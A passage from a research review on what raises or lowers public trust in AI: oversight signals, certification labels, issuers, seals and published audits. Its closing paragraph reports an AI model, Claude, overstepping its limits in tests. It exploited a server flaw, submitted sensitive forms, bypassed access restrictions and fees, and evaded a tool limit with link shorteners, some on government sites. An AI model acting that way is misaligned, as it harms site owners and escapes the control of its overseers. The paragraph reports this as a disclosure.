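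In another experiment, reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), researchers at Paderborn University in Germany had 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online sort images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The images were either abstract shapes or pictures that could be real photographs or fakes. The advice became much worse for part of the experiment. The researchers told some participants to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave the others neutral instructions.

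Participants who received the sceptical instructions performed worse than the others and reported about the same levels of trust and distrust. If even a direct instruction to be sceptical does not lower people's trust in an AI, a passing mention of a human reviewer seems unlikely to lower it much. However, the researchers divided 131 people among two kinds of images, two settings and two sets of instructions, so they could have missed a small effect on trust.

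Participants' trust also did not follow the quality of the advice. After the period of bad advice, trust rose and distrust fell, although the researchers had expected trust to fall. Perhaps people were relieved when the advice improved again, or had not noticed how bad it had been.

We can learn little from either set of experiments about patients or job applicants, who hear that somebody else checks an AI and rarely see its mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants lost trust while handling the system's errors themselves, so they did not need to infer anything from the presence of a reviewer. The results are more relevant to overseers. A doctor who corrects an AI's obvious errors all day may come to think it is worse than it is, and patients who ask her about it will hear that opinion.

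### Supervisors in robotaxis

Robotaxis are a plausible example of the warning effect. Some have a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. Others have nobody in the front, but remote staff can help when the car gets stuck. A company testing a new system usually starts with safety drivers and removes them once it is confident enough, so a passenger who sees one can reasonably infer that the company does not yet trust the software to drive alone.

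The signalling argument applies here too, but the safety driver can also brake, so passengers may trust the software less when a safety driver is present and still feel safer during the ride.

Remote operators are less likely to reassure people, because passengers cannot see them and they may be unable to react in time to prevent a crash. Passengers who thought the car drove entirely by itself might also be disappointed to learn that it sometimes needs help. An operator who only responds to the car's requests for guidance around a blocked road is a different safeguard from one who steers it, so how a company describes the operator's role could matter a lot.

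Passengers' comments in the news are weak evidence of how visible oversight affects trust, even when there are many of them. People who ride with a safety driver are usually riding in an earlier version of the system, often in a city where robotaxis are new. If they are more nervous than later passengers, the safety driver may not be the reason. A company could find out more by telling a random half of its passengers about its remote operators when they book, then asking all passengers separate questions about the software and the ride.

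### What would a clean test look like?

A direct test of the warning effect would vary only whether somebody else checks an AI and measure what people think of the AI itself. None of the experiments in the table does both.

| Study | What differed between groups | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann, 2025 | Whether someone disclosed AI use, in some cases with a human review | The person or firm that used AI |
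| Matveev and Matveeva | No label, AI label, or AI label that mentioned human editing | The text |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice from a physician, an AI, or both | The advice |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Comments by a human, an AI, or both, or with no label | The commenter |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | How and when a doctor used AI | The decision and the doctor or clinic |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Benefits and risks of AI | The government |
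| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Warnings about a fault | The AI |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | How users gave feedback | The AI |
| *Interacting with fallible AI* | Whether users were told to be sceptical | The AI's advice |

None of these experiments both varied whether a human took part and asked people to rate the AI. Those that varied human involvement asked people to rate a text, a piece of advice, a person or a decision. The experiments could therefore have missed a warning effect on trust in the AI. For example, when Reis and colleagues found that adding a physician made no difference, participants might have thought worse of the AI and better of the checking, with the two changes cancelling out.

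A clean test would tell every participant that an AI writes the prescriptions, so that disclosing the AI could not explain any differences between groups. One group would be told nothing about oversight, another that a doctor checks every prescription, and a third that nobody does. Everyone would estimate how many of the AI's prescriptions are wrong before any check, and how many wrong prescriptions reach patients. If the group told about the doctor gave a higher first estimate than the group told nothing, mentioning the check would have warned them about the AI. If they also gave a lower second estimate, it would have reassured them too.

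The researchers could then test whether people were drawing an inference from the doctor's presence by telling half of each group how often the AI makes mistakes, say, 3% of the time. For people who believe this figure, knowing that a doctor checks the AI adds no information about its accuracy, so the warning effect should disappear in that half. If they still felt uneasy about the AI when they read about the doctor, the cause would more likely be that the text had made them think about mistakes.

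Such an experiment would need many participants. The warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and a sentence about a doctor might well have a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each, roughly four times as many as Reis and colleagues had.

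## Do certification labels raise trust?

Unlike a human reviewer, a certification label gives people who believe it a direct reason to trust the AI itself, because the label is about the software. Experiments on labels also usually measure how much people say they trust the AI, which the experiments on human reviewers did not do.

In most of these experiments, labels raised trust, sometimes by a lot, but in one they generally made no difference. The experiments differ in how much the researchers told people about the label, who had supposedly issued it, and what the comparison group read, which could explain much of why their results conflict. Participants rated imaginary AI systems, so the experiments measured first impressions.

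### A real label in Switzerland

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed the Digital Trust Label for digital services. When a company requests an audit for the label, outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee of experts then checks their report. The label is valid for three years, with two audits during that time.

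Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested a certification label on 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each AI and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two AIs again, knowing that both now had the label.

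| | Without the label | With the label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

All four gains were statistically significant but modest, since people still trusted a labelled AI for high-stakes uses less than an unlabelled AI for low-stakes ones.

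The survey had no comparison group. Everyone rated each AI twice and could see that only the label had changed. When asked between the two ratings, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label. Someone who has just said this may give a higher second rating to be consistent. The gains could therefore be larger than a label would produce if people came across it while using an app.

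Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had a stronger effect when the stakes were high. More participants also preferred to see the label on the high-stakes AI (63%) than on the low-stakes one (22%). But the label may have raised trust in the high-stakes AI more only because that trust started lower. Trust in the low-stakes AI started at 67 out of 100, so it could rise by at most 33 points, and the label produced 20% of that possible rise. For the high-stakes AI, the label produced 18% of the possible rise.

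The team also interviewed 12 people, whose main worries about AI were who stores their data, who could steal it and who else might receive it. They thought the label dealt with these worries well. But they noticed that it didn't cover how often an AI is right, and one suggested adding a criterion for that. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

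The interviewees did not always understand what the label certified. Its definition of security matched what 11 of the 12 had in mind, but its definition of "fair user interaction" matched for only two. A job applicant who sees the label on an employer's hiring software could easily conclude that the software picks the best candidates, though none of the label's four categories directly covers that.

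### An invented label

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) designed a label for "trustworthy AI" and tested it in three experiments. They compared separate groups to avoid asking the same people twice. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to decide whom to interview. One group saw the label and an explanation of it, and another did not.

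The researchers measured two kinds of trust by having participants rate statements on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is a judgement about competence and reliability (e.g. "MyJob is competent"). Affective trust is closer to an emotional bond (e.g. "MyJob cares about my well-being").

The first experiment had 128 participants and the second had 232. The researchers recruited them through social media and direct messages, and most were young, had a degree and lived in Germany. The second experiment added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The third experiment used only the detailed label and had 846 participants, 93% of whom lived in the UK. Its sample was designed to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

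| Experiment | Label | Gain in cognitive trust | Gain in affective trust | Gain in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The figures for the first two experiments adjust for how well participants thought they understood AI, while those for the third are simple differences between averages. Every gain was statistically significant. Even in the third experiment, the gains were large for this field, at about 0.7 standard deviations for cognitive trust and 0.8 for affective trust. By contrast, Reis and colleagues found no measurable gain when they told people that a physician had revised an AI's medical advice.

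The third experiment also varied the stakes. Half the participants read about hiring and university admissions, and the other half about recommendations for music and television series. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.77 points and affective trust by 0.99 for the music AI, and by 0.81 and 0.87 for the hiring AI. These differences were not statistically significant, although participants saw the hiring decision as more consequential. This fits the idea that Scharowski and colleagues found a larger gain for high-stakes uses mainly because trust in them started lower.

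The simple label had about twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, although de Almeida and colleagues recruited people in the same way and followed the same procedure. The gap between the two gains in cognitive trust is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. People who respond to a social media message may differ from month to month in ways that nobody measured. The third experiment deserves the most weight because it was much larger and its participants were more like the general public.

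But along with the logo, its participants read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified that the system met certain criteria. Anyone who believes this has good reason to agree that the system is competent. Most people who see a label on an app will not read such an explanation, and we cannot tell from the experiments how much effect the logo would have without it. De Almeida and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the label came across as intended, and that its novelty may have affected the results.

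The researchers expected the label to work mainly through cognitive trust, because an audit can examine competence and reliability. They conclude that it does, but the evidence is mixed. Only the second experiment found a significantly larger effect on cognitive trust than on affective trust. In the third, the effect on affective trust was slightly larger. An audit might show that MyJob treats applicants fairly, but it can't show that MyJob cares about their well-being. So people may have formed a better general impression of the labelled system and then rated it higher on everything.

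### When the comparison group reads that there is no label

In the third experiment, all participants read that some AI systems had received a certification label. The comparison group then read that the system they were rating "has not received a certification label". De Almeida and colleagues included this sentence so that both groups would know labels existed and wouldn't have to guess whether the system had one.

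Comparing software described as certified with software described as lacking a label is a sensible way to isolate the effect of certification, but few people face that comparison in ordinary life. Employers do not usually announce that their software lacks a label. An applicant who read this might suspect that the software failed an audit or that the employer avoided one.

The gain of 0.79 points in cognitive trust may therefore reflect both a rise in the group that saw the label and a drop in the group that was told there was none. The group with the label gave an average rating of 5.06, and the group without it gave 4.27. If people who read nothing about labels would have given 4.50, the label raised trust by 0.56 points and the sentence about the missing label lowered it by 0.23. If they would have given 4.27, the whole gain was due to the label.

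The experiment had no such group, so it cannot show how much of the gap the sentence created. The article does not mention a similar sentence in the first two experiments, where the gains in trust were mostly larger, so a label can probably raise trust without one. But those participants were younger and mostly German, and the gains varied so much that we would learn little by subtracting one experiment's result from another's. The comparison group in the third experiment also gave ratings close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that the sentence did not make people deeply suspicious.

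Adding a third group that read nothing about labels would be an easy way to show whether the label raised trust or being told there was no label lowered it. The answer could change over time, however. If labels became as common on AI products as energy ratings are on fridges, people would notice a missing one without being told.

### An experiment in which seals generally had no effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result. Seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted the AI, but participants who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the AI more. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they could not easily choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

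This could explain why the other two teams found gains. Scharowski and colleagues' label came from a non-profit foundation that had worked with academics and consumer protection experts. De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment described a specialist foundation with a panel of experts. Participants in both studies therefore read about the kind of issuer people tend to approve of, along with a favourable account of how it worked. A seal from an institution that people distrust or have never heard of would probably raise trust less.

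The finding about issuers could also arise because some people are more trusting in general, and trust both the institution and the AI regardless of the seal. Orbán and Stefkovics found a similar link in Hungary between trust in public institutions and trust in AI decisions. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare people who trust the issuer equally, showing some of them the AI with the issuer's seal and others the same AI without it.

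Another possible reason for the conflict is that people did not understand some of the seals. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification of AI systems more than anything else from a seal, yet understood verification seals the least. A company could therefore get the kind of seal its customers most want and gain nothing from it because customers don't understand it.

Labels may also have little effect on an AI that people already trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes an earlier theory that labels raise trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness, the "trust tipping point", but add nothing above it. In the Swiss survey, however, the label raised trust in low-stakes AI from 67 to 73 out of 100. Any tipping point must therefore be quite high, at least for people whom researchers have just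 asked to think about a label.

Stated preferences do little to resolve the conflict, because people can prefer a labelled product while trusting it hardly any more than an unlabelled one. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites a survey by Todd and Seay (2020) in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers considered professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. In the Swiss survey, 81% would rather use an AI with a label than one without.

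### Labels with several levels

All of these labels were either present or absent. A label with several levels can also show that a product rates poorly, as energy and nutrition labels do. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a traffic-light label. Green meant that a product met the European expert group's seven requirements to a high degree, yellow to an intermediate degree and red to a low degree.

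The 100 participants were German speakers living in Germany or Austria. Each rated 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had no label and the rest had a label in one of the three colours, all mixed together. Without a label, average trust was 2.5 out of 5 for the fridges and 2.4 for the voice assistants.

Compared with no label, a green label raised trust, a red label lowered it, and a yellow label made little difference. The pattern was similar for people's acceptance of the products and their intention to use them. An earlier study with 102 participants, Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), tested labels for data security and privacy. It also found that people trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with an intermediate rating.

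So an informative label lowers trust when it shows that a product is worse than people had assumed. This differs from the warning effect, in which the examination itself alarms people. The yellow label helps test for that effect because it also shows that somebody examined the product. Yellow products did no better or worse than unlabelled ones, which suggests that the examination itself neither alarmed nor reassured people. But the two effects could have cancelled out, or a mediocre result could have offset some reassurance.

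Pfeuffer considers it a bias to trust unlabelled products a moderate amount, because people have no information to justify it. But a person who knows nothing about a product has good reason to expect it to be average. If people take a yellow label to mean average, they are right to trust products with a yellow label and products with no label equally. They will trust some products too much and others too little, but they have no way of knowing which.

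The study's design probably made the colours more influential than they would be in a shop. Participants saw one product after another and had little to judge each by except the colour, a picture, an invented logo and sometimes an advertising slogan. The slogans had no effect on their ratings. Pfeuffer deliberately did not explain how the seven requirements were combined into one colour, or how well a product had to do to get a green light. People adjusted their trust to the colour anyway, which suggests that a label with lax standards could be as persuasive as a strict one, at least at first.

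Participants who said they knew more about AI responded more strongly to the label, trusting green products more and red products less than others did. The same was true of participants who trusted AI more in general. Pfeuffer suggests that people may need some knowledge of AI to benefit from a label, but she cautions that some participants may have trusted red products so little that their trust had little room to fall further. Half of the participants had a university degree and 71 of the 100 were men, so the result may not hold for the whole population.

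The colours did not affect how people later rated the brands, perhaps because they had seen each brand only once. If this result holds generally, one product's rating would do little to help or harm the company's other products.

A label's form matters as well as its content. Pfeuffer's earlier study compared the traffic-light label with written labels that gave the same rating. The written labels led to more trust and less anxiety, but participants were willing to pay a higher premium for better-rated products when the labels were graphical. A regulator and a company's sales department might therefore prefer different designs.

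### What happens to systems without a label

Labelling one system can lower people's trust in another that has no label. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, every participant rated two systems. In one group, only the first system had the label, and in the other, neither did. People in the group with the label gave the second system 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 in the other group. They were also less inclined to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). The 0.13-point difference in affective trust was not statistically significant.

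This drop cannot be due to the sentence about the missing label, because both groups read that the second system had not received one. But it's unclear how well the experiment shows that seeing a label on one system lowers trust in the next, because the article does not make clear whether the labelled system always came first. It describes the order of the systems as random, with half of the participants seeing the admissions or television AI before the hiring or music AI. If the label always stayed with the hiring or music AI, many people in the first group rated the unlabelled system before they had seen the label, so the contrast could not have influenced them. This problem does not arise if the labelled system always came first and only the descriptions changed places.

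If the drop is real, labels could reduce trust in AI as a whole while they are still rare. In this experiment, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.79 points for the system that had it and lowered it by 0.29 points for the one that did not. If these effects stayed the same however many systems had labels, average trust would rise by 0.25 points with labels on half of all systems and fall by about 0.18 points with labels on 10% of them. The break-even point would be about 27%. These figures are rough because the effects would probably change as labels spread. Still, a company's experience with its own label is a poor guide to how labels affect public trust in AI, because it leaves out the effect on unlabeled systems.

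Whether such a drop in trust would be bad depends on why the other systems lack a label. If they failed the audit, people ought to trust them less. The drop is undeserved if their developers are small companies that cannot afford an audit, or are still waiting for one. De Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would make the undeserved drop worse.

When companies can choose whether to show a label, economic reasoning suggests that people should be quite suspicious of products without one. Suppose every company can have its product rated red, yellow or green at little cost, then show or hide the result. Companies with a green rating will show it. The unlabeled products are then all yellow or red, so companies with a yellow rating do better by showing it too. Only companies with a red rating still have a reason to hide it, so a customer who follows this reasoning will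 treat a missing label as a red one.

Pfeuffer's participants treated a missing label as yellow, but nobody had told them that companies could choose whether to have one. Real customers often don't know that a label exists, and real companies have innocent reasons for not having one. Pfeuffer argues that this uncertainty is a weakness of voluntary all-or-nothing labels, since people cannot tell whether an unlabeled product failed its assessment or was never assessed. She would make labels with several levels compulsory for AI products. People could then infer little about a product's quality from a missing label, though they might suspect the seller of breaking the law.

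### Who should issue the label?

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, randomly assigned 404 people in the UK to consider one of four certifiers: the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial company that certifies other companies' AI, or the AI's own provider, which would declare that the AI met an industry standard. Everyone read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards. They then rated their approval of that certifier for eight uses of AI, from predicting crime to setting insurance prices.

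On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for an NGO, 4.19 for a commercial certifier and 4.17 for the provider itself. The government scored significantly higher than the commercial certifier and the provider, but not significantly higher than the NGO. Blösser and Weihrauch had chosen the UK partly because trust in government is low there compared with the rest of Europe, which would make a preference for government certification harder to find.

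The preference also depended on what the AI was used for. In health and safety, people approved of the government as a certifier more than of either for-profit option. In finance and in social decisions such as allocating housing, approval of the four certifiers did not differ significantly. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may prefer the government where it already does most of the regulating.

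People approved of a company certifying its own AI as much as an outside firm doing it, which is surprising because independence is supposed to be the main reason to hire an outside certifier. Participants may not have understood the difference, or they may have thought that a firm that makes its money from certificates has too much reason to grant them. Each participant also rated only one certifier, so nothing drew attention to the contrast. The differences were larger in a pilot study where 302 people rated all of the options. But people usually see one seal at a time, so the smaller differences in the main study are probably the better guide to how they would react.

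People can approve of a certifier without trusting the AI it certifies, and none of Blösser and Weihrauch's participants rated an AI both with and without a government certificate. Still, the results fit well with Wischnewski and colleagues' finding. Together, they suggest that a government seal would raise trust in a medical AI more than a commercial seal would. If patients in Utah resemble the British participants, those who mistake the state's permission for certification may be especially inclined to trust Nolla's AI.

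Interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users in 2026 also found a preference for independent certifiers. OwnYourAI's summary of that research, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, reports that lay users favoured independent organisations most, followed by government agencies, and that only one lay user supported certification by private companies. The experts shared the worry that private companies would have a conflict of interest.

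Lay users tended to take a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while the experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Lay users favoured annual checks, but the experts wanted new checks after updates. The experts have a good point, because an update can suddenly change how an AI system behaves, and a label that is valid for years may end up on software that no auditor has seen. The experts also thought that where an AI supports medical decisions, certifiers should assess how well the doctor and the AI perform together. A label based on that assessment would be closer to what patients need to know than a label for the software alone.

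Universities may be promising issuers, though Blösser and Weihrauch did not test them. Their paper cites a survey of 6,054 people in five countries, including the UK, who most trusted universities and research bodies to develop and govern AI, and least trusted governments and commercial organisations. Someone who doubts that civil servants can build good software may still want them to inspect it, because developing AI and certifying it are different jobs. This could explain why the survey seems to contradict the paper's own result for the government.

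People who trust a label may be unsure what they are trusting. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label to describe how well a model performs. Someone could believe that a label is completely accurate and still not want an AI to decide on their loan. Another interviewee thought that the users of AI should do the certifying themselves, "quite democratically". Users would then not have to depend on the companies, but most could not test a system for security flaws or bias.

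### Scepticism about seals

Websites have long displayed privacy and security seals, so research on them may show what will happen when AI labels become familiar. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) report that companies usually pay between $2,500 and $75,000 a year for a web seal, but that doubts about whether seals are credible are growing. Some websites display fake seals, and one survey found that some consumers trust a website less if it has a seal.

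Issuers have also given people reasons to doubt seals. TRUSTe, a well-known American company, sold a privacy seal. According to Lins and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display the seal without properly assessing whether they met its privacy standards. If an issuer doesn't check, any company willing to pay can get a seal, so the seal is no evidence of quality.

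In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of a seal when they thought it was unreliable or its issuer was not credible. Sceptical people felt less protected and mistrusted the company that displayed the seal, partly because they thought it was trying to manipulate them. A dubious seal can therefore make people trust a company less, rather than just failing to reassure them.

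Lins and colleagues also suggest that earlier research on web seals was so positive because researchers had often tested well-known seals and introduced them to participants favourably. The experiments that found gains from AI labels have the same limitation. Scharowski and colleagues used a real label backed by a careful audit, and de Almeida and colleagues described a panel of experts. Neither team tested a label with a doubtful issuer, so their results are best read as estimates of the effect a credible, well-explained label can have.

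De Almeida and colleagues' experiments also show how easy it might be to abuse people's trust in labels. Participants had never seen the label before and could not check the description of the experts, but they still trusted the AI more. A dishonest company could design a logo and write a similar paragraph about its own software. In the 2026 interviews, lay users wanted strict laws and penalties to prevent this, while the experts interviewed put more emphasis on technical safeguards, such as digital labels that are hard to forge.

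Too many labels could be a problem even if all were honest. One person Scharowski and colleagues interviewed said there were now 20 labels for organic food and consumers could hardly tell them apart. Another admitted to often not reading such messages. Interviewees thought a label would matter only if many companies took part, and they wanted to know who awarded it and how. Publishing the audit behind a label would answer some of those questions for people willing to read it.

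People would also expect more of systems that carry a familiar label, so a serious failure by one might damage trust in the others.

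## Does publishing audits, tests and incidents raise trust?

Publishing an audit of an AI system should raise trust only if people notice it, believe it and find the results better than they expected. In two experiments in Belgium, statements about safeguards on government AI made little or no difference to trust. Publishing how accurate individual systems are seems to help people avoid bad ones, without making them use AI more overall. Researchers have hardly studied how the public reacts to real audits or incident reports.

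### Three kinds of disclosure

An organisation can announce that its AI has been audited, publish the findings, or report what has gone wrong in use. All three count as transparency, but people learn very different things from each.

Announcing an audit works much like a label. People learn that somebody examined the system and will probably assume it passed, since few companies would advertise a failed audit. The announcement is unlikely to disappoint anyone, except perhaps people who had never thought the system needed an audit.

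Publishing findings can raise or lower trust, depending on what people had assumed. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. A patient who thought the software was almost always right would trust it less after learning this, while one who suspected it was little better than guesswork would trust it more. Both patients' trust may end up better calibrated.

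An incident report nearly always reflects badly on the AI, but it can reflect well on the company for looking for problems and admitting to one. People can learn little from it about how often the AI fails unless they also know how often it has run. One serious error in ten uses would be much more alarming than one in ten million.

### Safeguards on government AI in Belgium

*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two survey experiments on whether a government can convince citizens that its AI is trustworthy. All participants read about three hypothetical projects of the Belgian federal government: one to find potholes, one to pick out tax returns with a high probability of fraud, and one to follow crowds through their mobile phones so that ambulances could be sent to the right places. They also read that independent experts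 had questions about privacy and data security, and that it is not always clear how an AI reaches its decisions.

Some participants then read one or more statements about safeguards.

| Experiment | Subject | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law | Independent data lawyers will supervise the projects, and legal rules will limit what government bodies can use AI for |
| First | Ethics | The AI's decisions must be completely explainable, and it must serve citizens' interests |
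| First | Data | The government uses only data it gathered itself, or only anonymised data from businesses |
| Second | Human in the loop | Civil servants who understand AI thoroughly evaluate its results before any final decision |
| Second | Fairness | Civil servants study every project for discrimination and add strict checks where the risk is high |
| Second | Security | A blockchain keeps a permanent record of every attempt to access the data |

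The statements had little effect on trust. In the second experiment, statements about fairness and security seemed to raise it slightly, but Kleizen and colleagues do not consider that result robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their trust far better than the statements did. Those who worried about privacy consistently trusted the projects less, whatever they had read about safeguards.

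The experiments were large enough to detect a big effect. The second had at least 597 participants, and if half of them read each statement, it had a good chance of detecting a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. De Almeida and colleagues' certification label raised cognitive trust by nearly three times that. However, the experiments could easily have missed a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation.

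One likely reason for the contrast is that the label told people an outside body had checked and approved a system, while in the Belgian statements the government mostly made promises about its own conduct. Even the independent lawyers had no findings yet. Each statement also had to cover three very different projects. A record of who accessed the data won't reassure people who don't want the government to have it at all. One participant called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them".

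Adding a physician to AI medical advice made no measurable difference in Reis and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the wording was vague. But the Belgian statement about a human in the loop was much clearer. It described competent officials, a thorough evaluation and a final human decision, and still had little effect. Vague wording is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed people in government and in NGOs. The officials were generally optimistic that better safeguards on a project would make people trust it. The people in NGOs relied on general ideas about how governments use AI, often with earlier scandals in mind, and did not seem to judge each project separately. Kleizen and colleagues conclude that safeguards may do more for trust in the long run by preventing new scandals than by being publicized. This is plausible, but a survey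 experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot test it.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closer to publishing test results. It draws on the economic theory of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones (the lemons). Buyers then pay only what an average product is worth, which may drive sellers of good products out of the market and leave buyers with worse products.

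The 330 participants each played 30 rounds, ten for each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, then learned whether the answer was correct. Correct answers earned money. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The systems changed after every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

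Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system. Erlei and colleagues call this partial disclosure. The good systems all scored about 90%. Two-thirds of the bad ones scored about 65%, but the rest scored as well as the good ones because they did well in tests and then failed in use. For another group of 30 people, nine of the systems were bad. This group also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify every bad one.

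To judge how well people used this information, Erlei and colleagues compared them with an ideal participant who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose that six of the ten systems are bad. Without scores, a system picked at random has a 40% chance of being good. The four good systems and two of the bad ones have high scores, so a high score raises the chance to 67%. The table shows how often a participant who delegates should get the right answer, calculated from the accuracy of the good and bad systems.

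| Bad systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking a system with a high score | Knowing which systems are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding for themselves would be correct about 55% of the time. An ideal participant should therefore delegate wherever the table shows more than 55%. When six systems are bad, delegating is worthwhile only if participants can see the scores. They shouldn't delegate even to a high-scoring system when nine are bad, because three of the four high-scoring systems are then bad.

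Partial disclosure changed which AI systems participants chose but not how often they delegated, although the researchers had predicted that people would use AI more when they had more information. Participants avoided bad systems at high rates and earned considerably more when three or six of the ten systems were bad, though the benefit shrank when nine were. The scores helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

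The scores worked well by the standard of appropriate reliance, because they shifted users from bad systems to good ones. A company or regulator that measured success by how many people used AI would have concluded that the scores had failed.

Even with full information, participants who could identify the one good system delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and so lost around 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. Some people may also prefer to decide for themselves, whatever the test results show.

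These were choices rather than ratings of trust, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The scores came from researchers with no product to sell, and participants found out after each round whether the answer was right. A patient may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never learn.

### When people already expect a good result

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how learning the accuracy of a single AI adviser affects people. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, saw the AI's guess and could then switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants learned the AI's accuracy rate.

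People who were given a figure for how good their adviser was relied less on the two weaker advisers than people who weren't, and about as much on the best one. Among people with the worst adviser, those who didn't see the figure ended up with fewer correct answers than they had reached on their own, while those who saw it avoided that loss.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' expectations. Participants had assumed that an AI would be better at this than the weaker advisers and roughly as good as the best one, so they learned something new only from a bad figure. If customers already believe that a company's AI works well, a favourable audit may help the company little, while an unfavourable one could do it a lot of harm. That gives the company a reason not to publish the results, though its customers would be better off with the information.

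An adviser that is right 60% of the time is useful in this game, but 60% does not sound very good, and it is quite possible that a figure of 95% would have raised reliance. The two experiments may have had different results because participants who learned that an AI was bad could choose another one in the first experiment, but could only go back to their own guess in the second.

### Bias audits and safety tests

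Very few experiments have tested the disclosures that matter most in practice, such as an outside auditor's report, a notice telling job applicants about a bias audit, or the results of a company's safety tests before it released a model. Studies of accuracy scores are an imperfect substitute, because a bias audit compares how software treats different groups, and most people don't know what a normal result looks like. If applicants read that hiring software selected 30% of men and 27% of women, some would conclude that it discriminates and others that it is fair. A notice saying only that the software had passed would be easier to understand, but it would give applicants little more information than a label.

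An experiment could separate the effect of announcing an audit from the effect of its findings by giving each applicant one of four notices: one with no mention of an audit, one that only announces it, one that reports good findings, or one that reports poor findings. If the bare announcement raised trust as much as good findings did, companies would have little reason to publish findings. If trust stayed higher after poor findings than with no mention of an audit, people would be rewarding the company for being open, or they might not have understood the figures.

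Other markets offer some evidence on published results. According to research that Erlei and colleagues review, displaying restaurants' hygiene grades prominently improved hygiene and drew customers to places with better grades. Public report cards on health care also influenced patients' choices, but they led some providers to select their patients, since treating sicker people can make results look worse. An AI company could similarly raise its published accuracy without improving its software by keeping it away from difficult cases.

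### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes four categories of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

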